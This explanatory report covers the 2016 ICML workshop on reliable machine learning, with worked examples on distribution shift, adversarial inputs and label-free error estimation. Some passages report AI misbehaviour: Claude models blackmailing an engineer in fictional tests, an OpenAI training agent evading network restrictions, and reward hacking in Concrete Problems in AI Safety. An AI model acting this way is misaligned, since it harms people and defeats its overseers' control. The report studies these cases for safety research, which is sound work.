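# The Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop at ICML 2016

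## The workshop, its organisers and its programme

Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild was a one-day research workshop held in New York on 23 June 2016 as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences. Its six organisers wanted to know how to be confident that a learning system that worked in the past will keep working on new inputs, or on inputs chosen to make it fail. In *CfP*, the workshop's call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) gave autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as examples of high-stakes uses that depend on an answer.

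A workshop serves a different purpose from the main programme of such a conference. In the programme book, ICML's *The 33rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2016), the chairs describe the workshops as meetings for "presenting late-breaking research and exploring new areas". For the main programme, they sought three reviews of every paper and accepted 322 of 1,320 submissions, about one in four. Workshop organisers recruit their own contributors and usually review them faster and more lightly. The Anomaly Detection workshop, which met a day after Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and had the same submission deadline, is a fair example of the usual practice. According to the notice from ICML (2016), its organisers promised decisions within nine days, let reviewers see authors' names, gave each accepted paper a poster and chose the best for talks. Acceptance at a workshop is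 therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance at the conference, but a workshop can bring together people who work on related problems under different names.

### Basic terms

A learning system fits its behaviour to examples. The *training distribution*, p, describes how often inputs and their right answers occur in the data the system learns from, and the *test distribution*, q, describes the same for the data it is later used on. A *loss function* assigns a number to each error, and training minimises the average loss under p, written L_p(f) for a system f. The loss that matters to the user, however, is L_q(f), the average under q. When p and q are the same, statistical theory limits how much the two averages can differ, and a good score on examples held back from training is good evidence of a good score later.

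*Distribution shift* is any difference between p and q, and it removes that assurance. ICML (2019), the page of a later workshop on uncertainty and robustness, gives the example of a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, which may be highly confident that a picture of a cat shows a particular digit. A standard digit classifier divides its confidence among the ten digits and has no option for "none of these".

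An *adversarial input* is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a system fail. Even a system with a tiny average loss can fail often under attack, because the attacker searches for the rare inputs on which it errs and supplies only those.

A *misspecified model* is one whose assumptions exclude the true relation in the data, however much data it is trained on. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the model can only be a straight line. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line by squared error is y = x − 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 1/6. At x = 3, the line gives about 2.8, but the true value is 9. The user would have had no warning of this from the original data, because the error is small for inputs between 0 and 1.

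### The call and the day

Jacob Steinhardt posted the call for papers on 5 April 2016, with a deadline of 1 May. The organisers asked for approaches that were principled or could offer performance guarantees, and grouped their questions under robustness, adaptation and monitoring. The workshop met on a Thursday, the day after the main conference ended and in the same week that the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. It took place in the Empire room, on the seventh floor of the Marriott Marquis hotel in Times Square. The programme book lists that day's workshops from 8:30 am to 4:30 pm.

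The workshop was one of 23 held over two days, and eleven others ran at the same time. The list in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) includes a large workshop on deep learning, one on differential privacy (a way of releasing data that limits the harm to any individual in it) and one on human interpretability, a subject close to the organisers' own interest in letting people monitor machines. Percy Liang took part in three of the twelve. Besides this one, in the Empire room, Liang was one of ten organisers of a workshop on non-convex optimisation at the nearby Westin and gave an invited talk at the interpretability workshop in Microsoft's offices.

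### The organisers

The call lists Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was involved in the later editions, joined in December.

Liang, then an assistant professor, was already working on almost exactly the workshop's question. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had recommended a grant of $255,160 for Liang's project on failure detection and robustness. The project abstract, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, starts from the observation that current algorithms rest on a tacit assumption that training and test conditions are similar. Changes in users'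 preferences or the loss of a sensor can break the assumption, and the resulting failures are often silent. Liang proposed three remedies. One was to stop training for a single distribution and to look instead for the system with the best worst case over a whole family Q of possible test distributions:

min over f of ( max over q in Q of L_q(f) )

The usefulness of this approach depends on how wide the family Q is. The real world may fall outside a family that is too narrow, but a system that guards against too wide a family may be of little use. The second remedy was to learn the hidden process behind the data as well as the visible outputs. The third was to test the assumptions while the system runs and switch to a reasonable fallback when they fail.

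A paper by Khani, Liang and colleagues from the same year shows what a guarantee could look like. Their problem was semantic parsing, or turning an ordinary sentence into a logical form that a computer can execute. Their program considers all the mappings that fit the training data, answers only when they agree, and otherwise abstains. If the true mapping is among the candidates, a unanimous answer must be right, so the program achieves complete precision by leaving some sentences unanswered. The method also worked in experiments on a standard set of questions about US geography. However, the guarantee holds only if the modelling assumptions are correct. Liang presented this work on 23 June, but at the interpretability workshop rather than this one.

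Steinhardt, a graduate student, wrote "Unsupervised Risk Estimation with only Conditional Independence Structure" with Liang, and it went to NIPS later in 2016. "Risk" here is the average loss L_q(f), and "unsupervised" means that nobody supplies the right answers for the new data. They asked how to estimate a system's error from unlabelled inputs alone, assuming that certain parts of the data are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. Such an estimate would address the silent failures described in Liang's abstract, because an operator could see the error rise before anyone had labelled the new cases.

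Dietterich brought a long career in machine learning to the workshop. The Future of Life Institute had recommended $200,000 for a project on what he called "unknown unknowns", the parts of the world that a system's designers have not modelled. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) reports an experiment from the project's first year that is relevant to the workshop's question. The team studied conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single guess and is meant to include the right one at a stated rate. If no label fits, the set is empty, which amounts to abstaining. The technique achieved the stated rate when the test items belonged to classes in the training data. The team then tested it on items from classes it had never seen. With a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees), adding more training data of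 the same kind, which usually improves a weak classifier, made the results worse, because the program became very confident that the new items belonged to familiar classes. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, behaved similarly when the team showed it images from the computer game Nethack.

Dietterich had been making the general case for months, in a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2016, "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence", and in talks with the same title in Shenzhen and Nanjing in May. In *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), Dietterich listed the methods in that address as robust optimisation, risk-sensitive objectives and anomaly detection.

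Critch and Taylor came from MIRI, an institute with different habits, where much of the research was mathematical. Its new papers that spring included two on logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason about mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted. In its May newsletter, however, MIRI (2016) announced a new programme with a machine-learning focus, in which half the team would study ways to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. In August, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the aim as knowing how to train smarter-than-human systems to carry out large, useful tasks. Critch was one of its four authors. One of its stated assumptions, that future AI might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning, connects this aim to work on systems as limited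 as a parser for geography questions. If the assumption holds, a method that detects an unfamiliar input or withholds a bad answer today might lead to one that matters later. If future systems work on other principles, the case for MIRI's interest in such methods is weaker.

The two groups had met before the New York workshop. MIRI's Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI) ran at the institute's new offices in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June, two days before ICML opened. Its first week dealt with transparency, or how people can understand a system's internal states and reasoning, and Dietterich gave an overview talk.

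Weller worked on inference in probabilistic graphical models, according to a Future of Life Institute biography (2015). These models are diagrams in which points represent uncertain quantities and lines represent direct dependence between them. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some quantities from what is known about others. Leaving out a line assumes that two quantities do not directly depend on each other, and if they do, the model is misspecified. Weller had earlier held senior trading and investment posts at Goldman Sachs, Salomon Brothers and Citadel. The main conference also accepted a paper by Weller, "Uprooting and Rerooting Graphical Models", according to Nuit Blanche's *ICML 2016 accepted papers are out* (2016).

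### What the participants discussed

The programme book has no timetable for the workshop, and the accounts of the day on Dietterich's and Liang's grant pages don't list speakers or accepted papers, so this section can describe the June programme only by subject. Kumar records four technical questions and some engineering advice.

One question was how to estimate causal effects. A treatment's effect on a patient is the difference between the outcomes with and without it, but nobody can observe both. An A/B test gets around this by assigning people to the two options at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in everything else. Medical records usually lack this randomisation. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the patients who took it may fare worse even though the drug helps. A system that learns from those records and then advises doctors will change who receives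 the drug, causing a distribution shift. The participants also discussed the problem in domain adaptation, where a system learns in one setting and has to perform in another.

Another question was how to train classifiers that withstand attacks on both test data and training data. In an attack on test data, the attacker changes the inputs but not the system, as when a spammer rewords a message until it passes the filter. In an attack on training data, the attacker plants false examples before or during training so that the system learns the wrong patterns. This is a problem for any method that assumes its training set is correct. Khani and Liang's unanimity rule, for instance, counts a mapping as a candidate only if it fits the examples, so a single false example could rule out the true mapping.

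The discussion of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, concerned the objective. The usual aim is the highest average reward. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 10, while a bold one earns 12 in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 100 in the other. An ordinary learner would choose the bold policy because its average is higher, at 10.88. A *risk-sensitive* objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If it scored each policy by its worst hundredth of runs, the cautious policy would score 10 and the bold one −100. The participants were especially interested in cases where the model may be misspecified and the observations are incomplete. These cases are hard because a wrong model or a short record is likely to miss rare disasters, and the objective can give weight only to outcomes that the learner's model or data indicate are possible.

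The last of the four questions came from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Participants asked how to guarantee that a learned policy for a *Markov decision process* satisfies requirements written in temporal logic. A Markov decision process is a standard model of a task, consisting of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Temporal logic is a language for statements about how events unfold, such as "the car never enters an occupied lane" or "the robot eventually returns to its charger". Such requirements differ from rewards because good driving elsewhere cannot make up for a collision. A proof about a decision process applies only to the process as written down. If engineers have estimated the probabilities from data, errors in those estimates carry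 over to the proof, and a change in the environment can make the proof no longer apply.

The engineering advice was more modest and needed no new theory. One recommendation was to have a red team, a group whose task is to attack the system, deliberately perturb or poison the data. Another was to make sure that the developers are measuring the right data. Both apply even to systems that nobody can prove anything about, and in 2016 these included most large neural networks.

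Dietterich judged that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions and that the work was excellent. Kumar attributes the same words to Liang, so both attributions probably come from one text. Dietterich and Liang had both helped to organise the workshop they were judging.

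## Robustness, adaptation and monitoring

The three headings in the call overlap, and Steinhardt also invited submissions that fitted none of them. The organisers were most interested in very novel inputs and in uses where failure has serious consequences. Both make the usual methods of machine learning harder to apply, because a system has no data on novel inputs to learn from and little opportunity to learn from mistakes when the consequences are serious.

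### Robustness

Under this heading, the organisers asked how a system could withstand novel or adversarial inputs, and how it could identify bad inputs and act cautiously where failure would have serious consequences. They also asked what to do when the training data depend on the system's behaviour or on other agents.

Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate of an input x (each pixel of a picture, for example) by at most ε. A designer who wants protection against this attacker has to minimise not the ordinary average loss but one in which each example counts at its worst:

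average over (x, y) of ( max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of loss(f(x + δ), y) )

Here y is the right answer and δ is the attacker's change. A linear classifier shows how much the maximum can matter. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 coordinates a weight of +1 or −1 and answers "yes" if the weighted sum is positive. An attacker who knows the weights raises every coordinate with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, for a total of 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.3. An input that scores −5 is therefore safe from noise, but the attacker can move it to +5. Engineers who tested only with random noise would conclude that the classifier was robust.

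For a linear classifier, the defender can calculate exactly how much an attacker could change the score. The maximum is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 10, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.01 cannot reverse any decision with a score above 10 or below −10. This is the kind of performance guarantee the organisers wanted. A neural network has no such simple formula. Its designers have to either search for damaging changes or calculate a bound that may be too loose to be useful, and a failed search does not prove that no damaging changes exist. The guarantee also covers only changes within the limit ε, so it does not cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by far more than 0.01.

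A system that cannot get every answer right may still be able to detect when it should not answer. Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 100 and a referral to a doctor a loss of 5. If the probability of error is e, the expected loss from answering is 100e, so the system should answer only when e is below 5%. However, e is hard to estimate. Dietterich's experiment with unseen classes suggests that a rule based on the classifier's own confidence could let through many of the inputs it was meant to stop.

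A separate detector for bad inputs has a different weakness. If one input in 1,000 is bad, and the detector catches 95% of the bad ones but also flags 2% of the good ones, then among 100,000 inputs it will flag 95 bad and 1,998 good. Fewer than one alarm in twenty is real, and the doctors who receive the referrals may stop reading them closely. Some tasks also lack an easy, safe fallback, such as driving in the fast lane of a motorway, where a car cannot just stop.

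The question about training data concerns systems whose decisions affect the data they later learn from. Suppose a lender's system refuses anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is below 80%, and it estimates 60% for a group whose true rate is 90%. The lender makes no loans to the group, so it never gets the repayment data that would correct the estimate. If the system had overrated the group, the lender would have lost money and discovered the mistake. One remedy is to approve 5% of the refused applicants at random and give each of their records a weight of 20, so that they represent everyone the system refused. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, which may be acceptable, but a hospital could not justify using the same method to give patients a treatment it believed harmful.

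The distribution of the data generally depends on the system in use. Retraining produces the system that does best on data gathered under the old one, but the data change again once the new system is running. The data also change when other people, such as spammers, respond to a system.

Recent work shows that a language model can improve on a test without becoming robust. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude in fictional scenarios that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on responses that declined the unethical option in about 10,000 similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data reduced it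 to about 1%.

However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. They had more success training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice was essential. When the team did not rewrite the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

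This is good evidence that similarity to the test poorly predicts what training will achieve elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that advice data make a model safe in general, because the audit also covers a limited set of situations and Anthropic designed it.

### Adaptation

One question in the call was how systems can detect and adapt to changes in their environment, especially large ones. The examples were "zero distributional overlap" between training and test data, misspecified models, and shifts in the underlying prediction function. Another question was how an autonomous agent should act in a radically new context when it is unsure of the loss function.

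The simplest change is in how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a system meets two types of input, A and B, and its error on each type stays the same after deployment:

| Input type | Share in training | Share in deployment | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 30% |

The overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% in training and 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2% in deployment. The system's error rate on each type is no higher than before, but most inputs are now of the type it handles worse.

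If the right answer for a given input has not changed, engineers can correct for the new mixture. Let ℓ(x) be the system's average loss on input x, with p and q the training and test distributions as before. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

L_q(f) = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x)

The last expression is an average over the training data, with each example weighted by q(x)/p(x), or p_test/p_train. In the example, the weight is 1/9 for type A and 9 for type B, so the weighted training error is 0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 30%, which is again 27.2%. Engineers can therefore estimate the deployment error, and retrain the system to make the weighted error small, without collecting new labels. They use unlabelled inputs from deployment to find out how common each type has become.

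Even when reweighting works, it reduces the effective sample size. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the 100 of type B now carry 90% of the total weight. The effective sample size, usually measured as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is only about 123. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, considered the method suitable only for small changes.

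Reweighting fails altogether for inputs that never occur in training. If a third type, C, makes up 20% of deployment inputs but is absent from training, p(C) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there are no examples to weight. The error on C could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall error is uncertain by 20 percentage points. If the training and deployment inputs don't overlap at all, every deployment input is like C, and the training data alone put no limit on the error.

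An engineer might instead assume that the model has captured a rule that holds everywhere. This works only if the model can express the rule, and a straight line cannot express y = x². The line fitted to that curve earlier on [0,1] was y = x − 1/6. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is 1 because both are 1/12, and it passes through the averages, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4.

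More data from [0,1] would only estimate the same line more precisely. If the model could be any quadratic curve, three exact points would determine the right one everywhere. A straight line can also fit well between 1 and 2, but it has to be a different line, 3x − 13/6. Adapting a misspecified model therefore means refitting it for each new range of inputs, which usually requires new labels. Steinhardt and Liang describe misspecified models as common in practice.

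A shift in the prediction function is harder to detect because the inputs may look the same as before. In a recession, for example, borrowers may default more often than last year's borrowers with the same incomes and debts. The lender's system would still make the same predictions, and the lender would learn of the change only when the loans went bad.

The question about the loss function arises because designers can assign values only to outcomes they have thought of. For example, a weeding machine might meet an unfamiliar plant that has a 95% chance of being a weed. Removing a weed gains 1 unit, while removing a plant the farmer values loses 50. A machine that acted on the most likely loss function would remove the plant, for an average result of 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55. Leaving it alone yields 0. If the machine can ask the farmer, and asking uses up 0.2 units, then asking is the best choice,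 with an average result of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. This calculation requires the machine's set of possibilities to include the farmer valuing the plant, and in a radically new context the possibility that matters may be missing.

The call named driverless cars as an application, and their ability to adapt has since been tested on public roads. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of Waymo's cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on 5 November 2026. Another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. To regain access,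 it must show that its cars can detect such hazards and respond to them safely.

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless good. The company reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that firm conclusions are difficult because the software and vehicles keep changing. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars, against 4.06 for people.

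But such an average depends on where the cars drive. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. If people crashed equally often in both cities, the same cars would crash about 72% less often than people with 90% of their miles in Phoenix, and about 39% less often with 90% in San Francisco. Only a small share of all miles are driven through construction closures, so even repeated failures there would barely affect the average.

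### Monitoring

Under their last heading, the organisers asked how people could judge for themselves whether a large system continues to perform well, and what tools would let them intervene when it does not.

The obvious way to measure a deployed system's error rate is to take a random sample of its recent decisions, have people supply the right answers and count the errors. An operator needs about 1,800 labelled cases to measure an error rate near 5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and a fresh sample whenever conditions may have changed. This is expensive if doctors have to supply the labels. A sample this size would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 decisions.

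Steinhardt and Liang's method needs no labels for the new inputs, but it needs an assumption, because otherwise the correct labels could be anything. Each input must split into three parts, or *views*, that are independent given the true label. For example, among patients with pneumonia, the appearance of the X-ray must not help predict the blood test result. The loss must also be a sum of terms in which each view contributes separately.

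A simplified case with three classifiers shows why this is enough. The true label y is +1 or −1, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the classifiers' answers. Each classifier has the same error rate on both labels, and their errors are independent given the label. The product c₁y is +1 when the first classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is b₁ = 2a₁ − 1, where a₁ is the classifier's accuracy. Since y² = 1, the product c₁c₂ equals (c₁y)(c₂y), and independence makes its average b₁b₂. An operator can calculate this average without knowing y by counting how often the two classifiers agree.

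Suppose they agree on 74% of inputs, which makes the average product 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Suppose the other two pairs give 0.40 and 0.30. Then

b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.40, b₂b₃ = 0.30

b₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

So b₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. If the first classifier is better than chance, b₁ is 0.8 and the classifier is 90% accurate. The same reasoning gives accuracies of 80% and 75% for the other two. Two classifiers would not have been enough, because a product of 0.48 fits both accuracies of 90% and 80% and accuracies of 98% and 75%.

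The sign has to be chosen because, as Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge, unlabelled data cannot reveal whether the meanings of the two labels were swapped after training. After such a swap, the classifiers would agree exactly as often as before but give mostly wrong answers. Their method tries every way of matching the groups it finds to the labels and reports the lowest resulting loss, which they call the "optimistic risk". This equals the true loss only if the system's predictions still match the correct labels on average.

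In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed learning accuracy from agreement. Steinhardt and Liang extended the idea from right-or-wrong answers to graded losses, such as the log loss, which penalises a system heavily for confident mistakes. For each view, they define a table of the average score for class i when the true class is j. Averaging products of scores across pairs and triples of views gives equations for these tables and for the frequency of each class. They solve the equations by tensor decomposition, then calculate the average loss from the tables and frequencies.

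The number of unlabelled inputs this takes grows with the number of classes and with 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error, but not with the number of parameters in the system. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many inputs. The estimate is harder when classes are rare or the views barely distinguish them. The result holds even when the model is misspecified or the training and test data do not overlap, because the method does not use the training distribution. It therefore addresses two of the large changes listed under adaptation.

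To test the method, Steinhardt and Liang made composite pictures of handwritten digits. For each picture they chose a digit, picked three images of it at random and took every third pixel from each, which guaranteed three independent views. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of these pictures and tested it on 10,000 others whose pixels they had dimmed according to their distance from the centre. The estimated loss stayed close to the true loss as the distortion grew.

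They also used the method to retrain the classifier without new labels. Under slight distortion, the retrained version did worse than the original. Under heavy distortion, it was far more robust and performed about as well as a classifier trained on the distorted pictures with their labels. Starting from only 300 labelled examples, it generally did well but less consistently.

The composites were built to satisfy the method's assumption, so these experiments show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds in real data. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and leave open what happens when the views are partly dependent. The simplified case suggests that the consequences can be serious. Suppose a shared blind spot makes all three classifiers wrong together on a tenth of the inputs, while they behave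 as before on the rest. The first classifier's true accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. But the classifiers now agree more often, so the average products rise to 0.532, 0.46 and 0.37, and the formula gives an accuracy of almost 91%, which an operator would see as a slight improvement. Classifiers trained on the same data could easily share such a blind spot.

Even a correct estimate is useful only if someone can act on it. An incident at OpenAI shows how much time can pass between an alarm and a response. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company then took more than two hours to stop the agent,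 going by the headline of Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. One of them is a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the delay as at most 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, and the system also stops the models' output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time people need to understand an alarm and decide what to do. 日本時事新聞 reports that a job now stops automatically, without waiting for a human decision, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This rule is practical because the forbidden event is easy to define. A gradual decline in the quality of a system's answers has no equally clear trigger, so the operator still needs a trustworthy estimate of the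 error.

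## The workshop and the paper Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Two days before the workshop met, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on how machine learning systems can cause accidents. Steinhardt was one of its six authors. The workshop and the paper also shared a funder and a central problem, so it is fair to treat them as part of the same academic shift toward safety. But the workshop's organisers mostly took the loss function as given and asked whether a system would keep its losses low on new inputs. The paper covers that question and also what happens when the designer has chosen the wrong loss function.

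### The order of events

The organisers had planned the workshop well before the paper appeared. ICML set 12 February 2016 as the deadline for workshop proposals and 18 March for its decisions, and Steinhardt posted the call for papers on 5 April. Steinhardt also submitted the paper to a public archive, on the morning of 21 June New York time. OpenAI announced it the same day in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), and Olah announced it for Google on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). The workshop followed on 23 June. Given these dates, neither the paper nor the workshop resulted from the other.

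One citation directly links the paper to the workshop. The 170 references in the paper's revised version, dated 25 July, include "Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models", which Shalini Ghosh and colleagues contributed to the workshop. Amodei and colleagues cite it for *model repair*, which means altering a trained model until it has certain safety properties. Model repair is related to a problem discussed at the workshop, how to prove that a learned policy meets its requirements.

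In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Dario Amodei describes how the paper began. He had worked on speech recognition at Baidu and Google, and had seen systems that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers do terribly on accents or background noise. These failures are examples of distribution shift, the workshop's main concern. When Amodei looked for earlier work on them, he found it scattered across largely unrelated parts of the literature. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn about AI smarter than people, and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems that existed or would exist within a few years.

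### Accidents and the five problems

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a real-world system. They sort accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrate each kind with a cleaning robot.

Two of the five problems arise from a wrong objective. The first is *negative side effects*. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The direct route takes 5 seconds but knocks over a vase, while a detour takes 8 seconds and spares it. The robot scores 5 points on the direct route and 2 on the detour, so it breaks the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but a real office contains too many other things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for general penalties on disturbing the environment. They propose an experiment in which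 a system has to move a block through a different random set of vases each time, without being told to avoid them.

The other is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make new ones. A designer might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. Bleach use would then stop being a good guide to cleanliness, because the robot could maximise it by pouring bleach down the drain.

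In *scalable oversight*, the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically evaluate it often. The true test of a clean office might be how happy the user would be after inspecting it for several hours. A robot in training needs thousands of judgements, so it must rely on signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues suggest showing the system its true reward in only a small fraction of runs but judging it on all of them. The system would have to learn which of the easier signs predict the true reward, and when they stop doing so. As a first experiment, they propose showing the reward in a random 10% of runs on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole.

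The last two problems can occur even when the objective is correct and practical to evaluate, because the system has not learned enough. *Safe exploration* concerns the harm a system may do while trying things out, as when the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers can guard against a few known dangers by hand, for example by giving a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb when it gets too close to the ground. They can't do this for a system that runs a power grid, because it can fail in too many ways to list. *Distributional shift* occurs when a system is used in conditions unlike those it learned in, as when a robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals goes on using them in an office.

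### Where the paper and the call agree

The paper's discussion of distributional shift is almost an extended answer to the workshop's question about adaptation. Amodei and colleagues want a system that often performs well on the test distribution and can detect when it is performing badly. They discuss reweighting the training data, but object that nobody can check the method's main assumption without labels from the new setting, so it can fail without anyone noticing.

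They see more promise in *partially specified* models, which make assumptions about only some features of the data. Their example is a linear regression. In one dimension, it is

y = w\*x + v

where w\* is the true slope and v is noise that averages zero at every value of x. Nothing else about the noise matters, and it may be much larger for some values of x than for others. Multiplying by x and averaging removes the noise term, which leaves w\* = average(xy) / average(x²). For any slope w, the average squared error at a given x is then

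(w − w\*)² x² + average(v²)

The second term is the same for every w, and the first is zero when w = w\*. The true slope is therefore the best choice at every x, however much the mixture of inputs changes. This result depends on the partial assumption that the errors average zero at each x, which was false for the straight line that the report fitted earlier to y = x².

Amodei and colleagues extend the idea to estimating a system's error without labels, citing work by Steinhardt and Liang. They also cite Khani and Liang's program, which abstains unless all its candidates agree. Much of this part of the paper therefore draws on research by two of the workshop's organisers, Steinhardt and Liang.

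The other problems match the call less closely:

| Problem in the paper | Nearest question in the call | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | How to handle novel inputs and large changes | Very little |
| Safe exploration | How to act cautiously when failure is costly | The danger comes from the system's own experiments |
| Scalable oversight | How people can monitor a system | Feedback is scarce during training, not only after deployment |
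| Reward hacking | What to do when a system affects its own training data | The objective rewards the wrong behaviour |
| Side effects | How to act when unsure of the loss function | The objective leaves out things people value |

Several of the paper's problems partly involve monitoring. Under distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues discuss estimating error from unlabelled data, which the workshop would count as monitoring, and detecting when a system faces inputs too unlike its training data for it to handle well. Under reward hacking, they suggest *trip wires*, which are weaknesses that engineers plant deliberately and watch, so that an alarm goes off if the system exploits one. But they mention transparency only in a list of related topics.

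The two agendas differ mainly on reward hacking and side effects. The robot that closes its eyes has zero loss in both training and deployment, because its loss is the amount of mess it sees. In the notation used earlier, L_p(f) = L_q(f) = 0, so the robot is perfectly reliable by that measure even though it is useless to its owner. A guarantee about L_q(f) cannot reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in L. The organisers came closest to this problem when they asked how an agent should act in a radically new context if it is unsure of the loss function. They also asked about training data that depend on the system's behaviour, which covers one of the paper's examples, in which a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type will win them more clicks and then treat the clicks as evidence of their appeal.

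The workshop's call covers attacks more broadly than the paper does. Its opening question includes adversarial inputs, and participants on 23 June discussed attacks on both training and test data. Amodei and colleagues list security as a related topic, which follows from their definition of accidents, since it excludes attacks. They discuss adversarial examples mainly as a cause of reward hacking. If a neural network calculates the reward, a system in training may find inputs that the network rates far too highly, as an attacker would, even though no attacker is involved. The same defences can work in both cases.

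### The 2015 letter and the grants

Both projects drew on a campaign that the Future of Life Institute had begun in 2015. That year the institute published an open letter on AI research, which had 8,600 signatures according to Amodei and colleagues. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the accompanying list of research priorities, which was meant to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Dietterich was among those who commented on it. Steinhardt used the same two adjectives in the workshop's call, adding "in the long run", and MIRI put them in the title of its colloquium.

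The Future of Life Institute then awarded grants to 37 research teams. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) gives the planned total as $7 million, from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Liang and Dietterich each held a grant, as did Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper and whose grant supported his work on it. Critch and Taylor benefited less directly. The institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists a paper by Critch, and another that Critch and Taylor co-wrote, under a grant to their MIRI colleague Benya Fallenstein.

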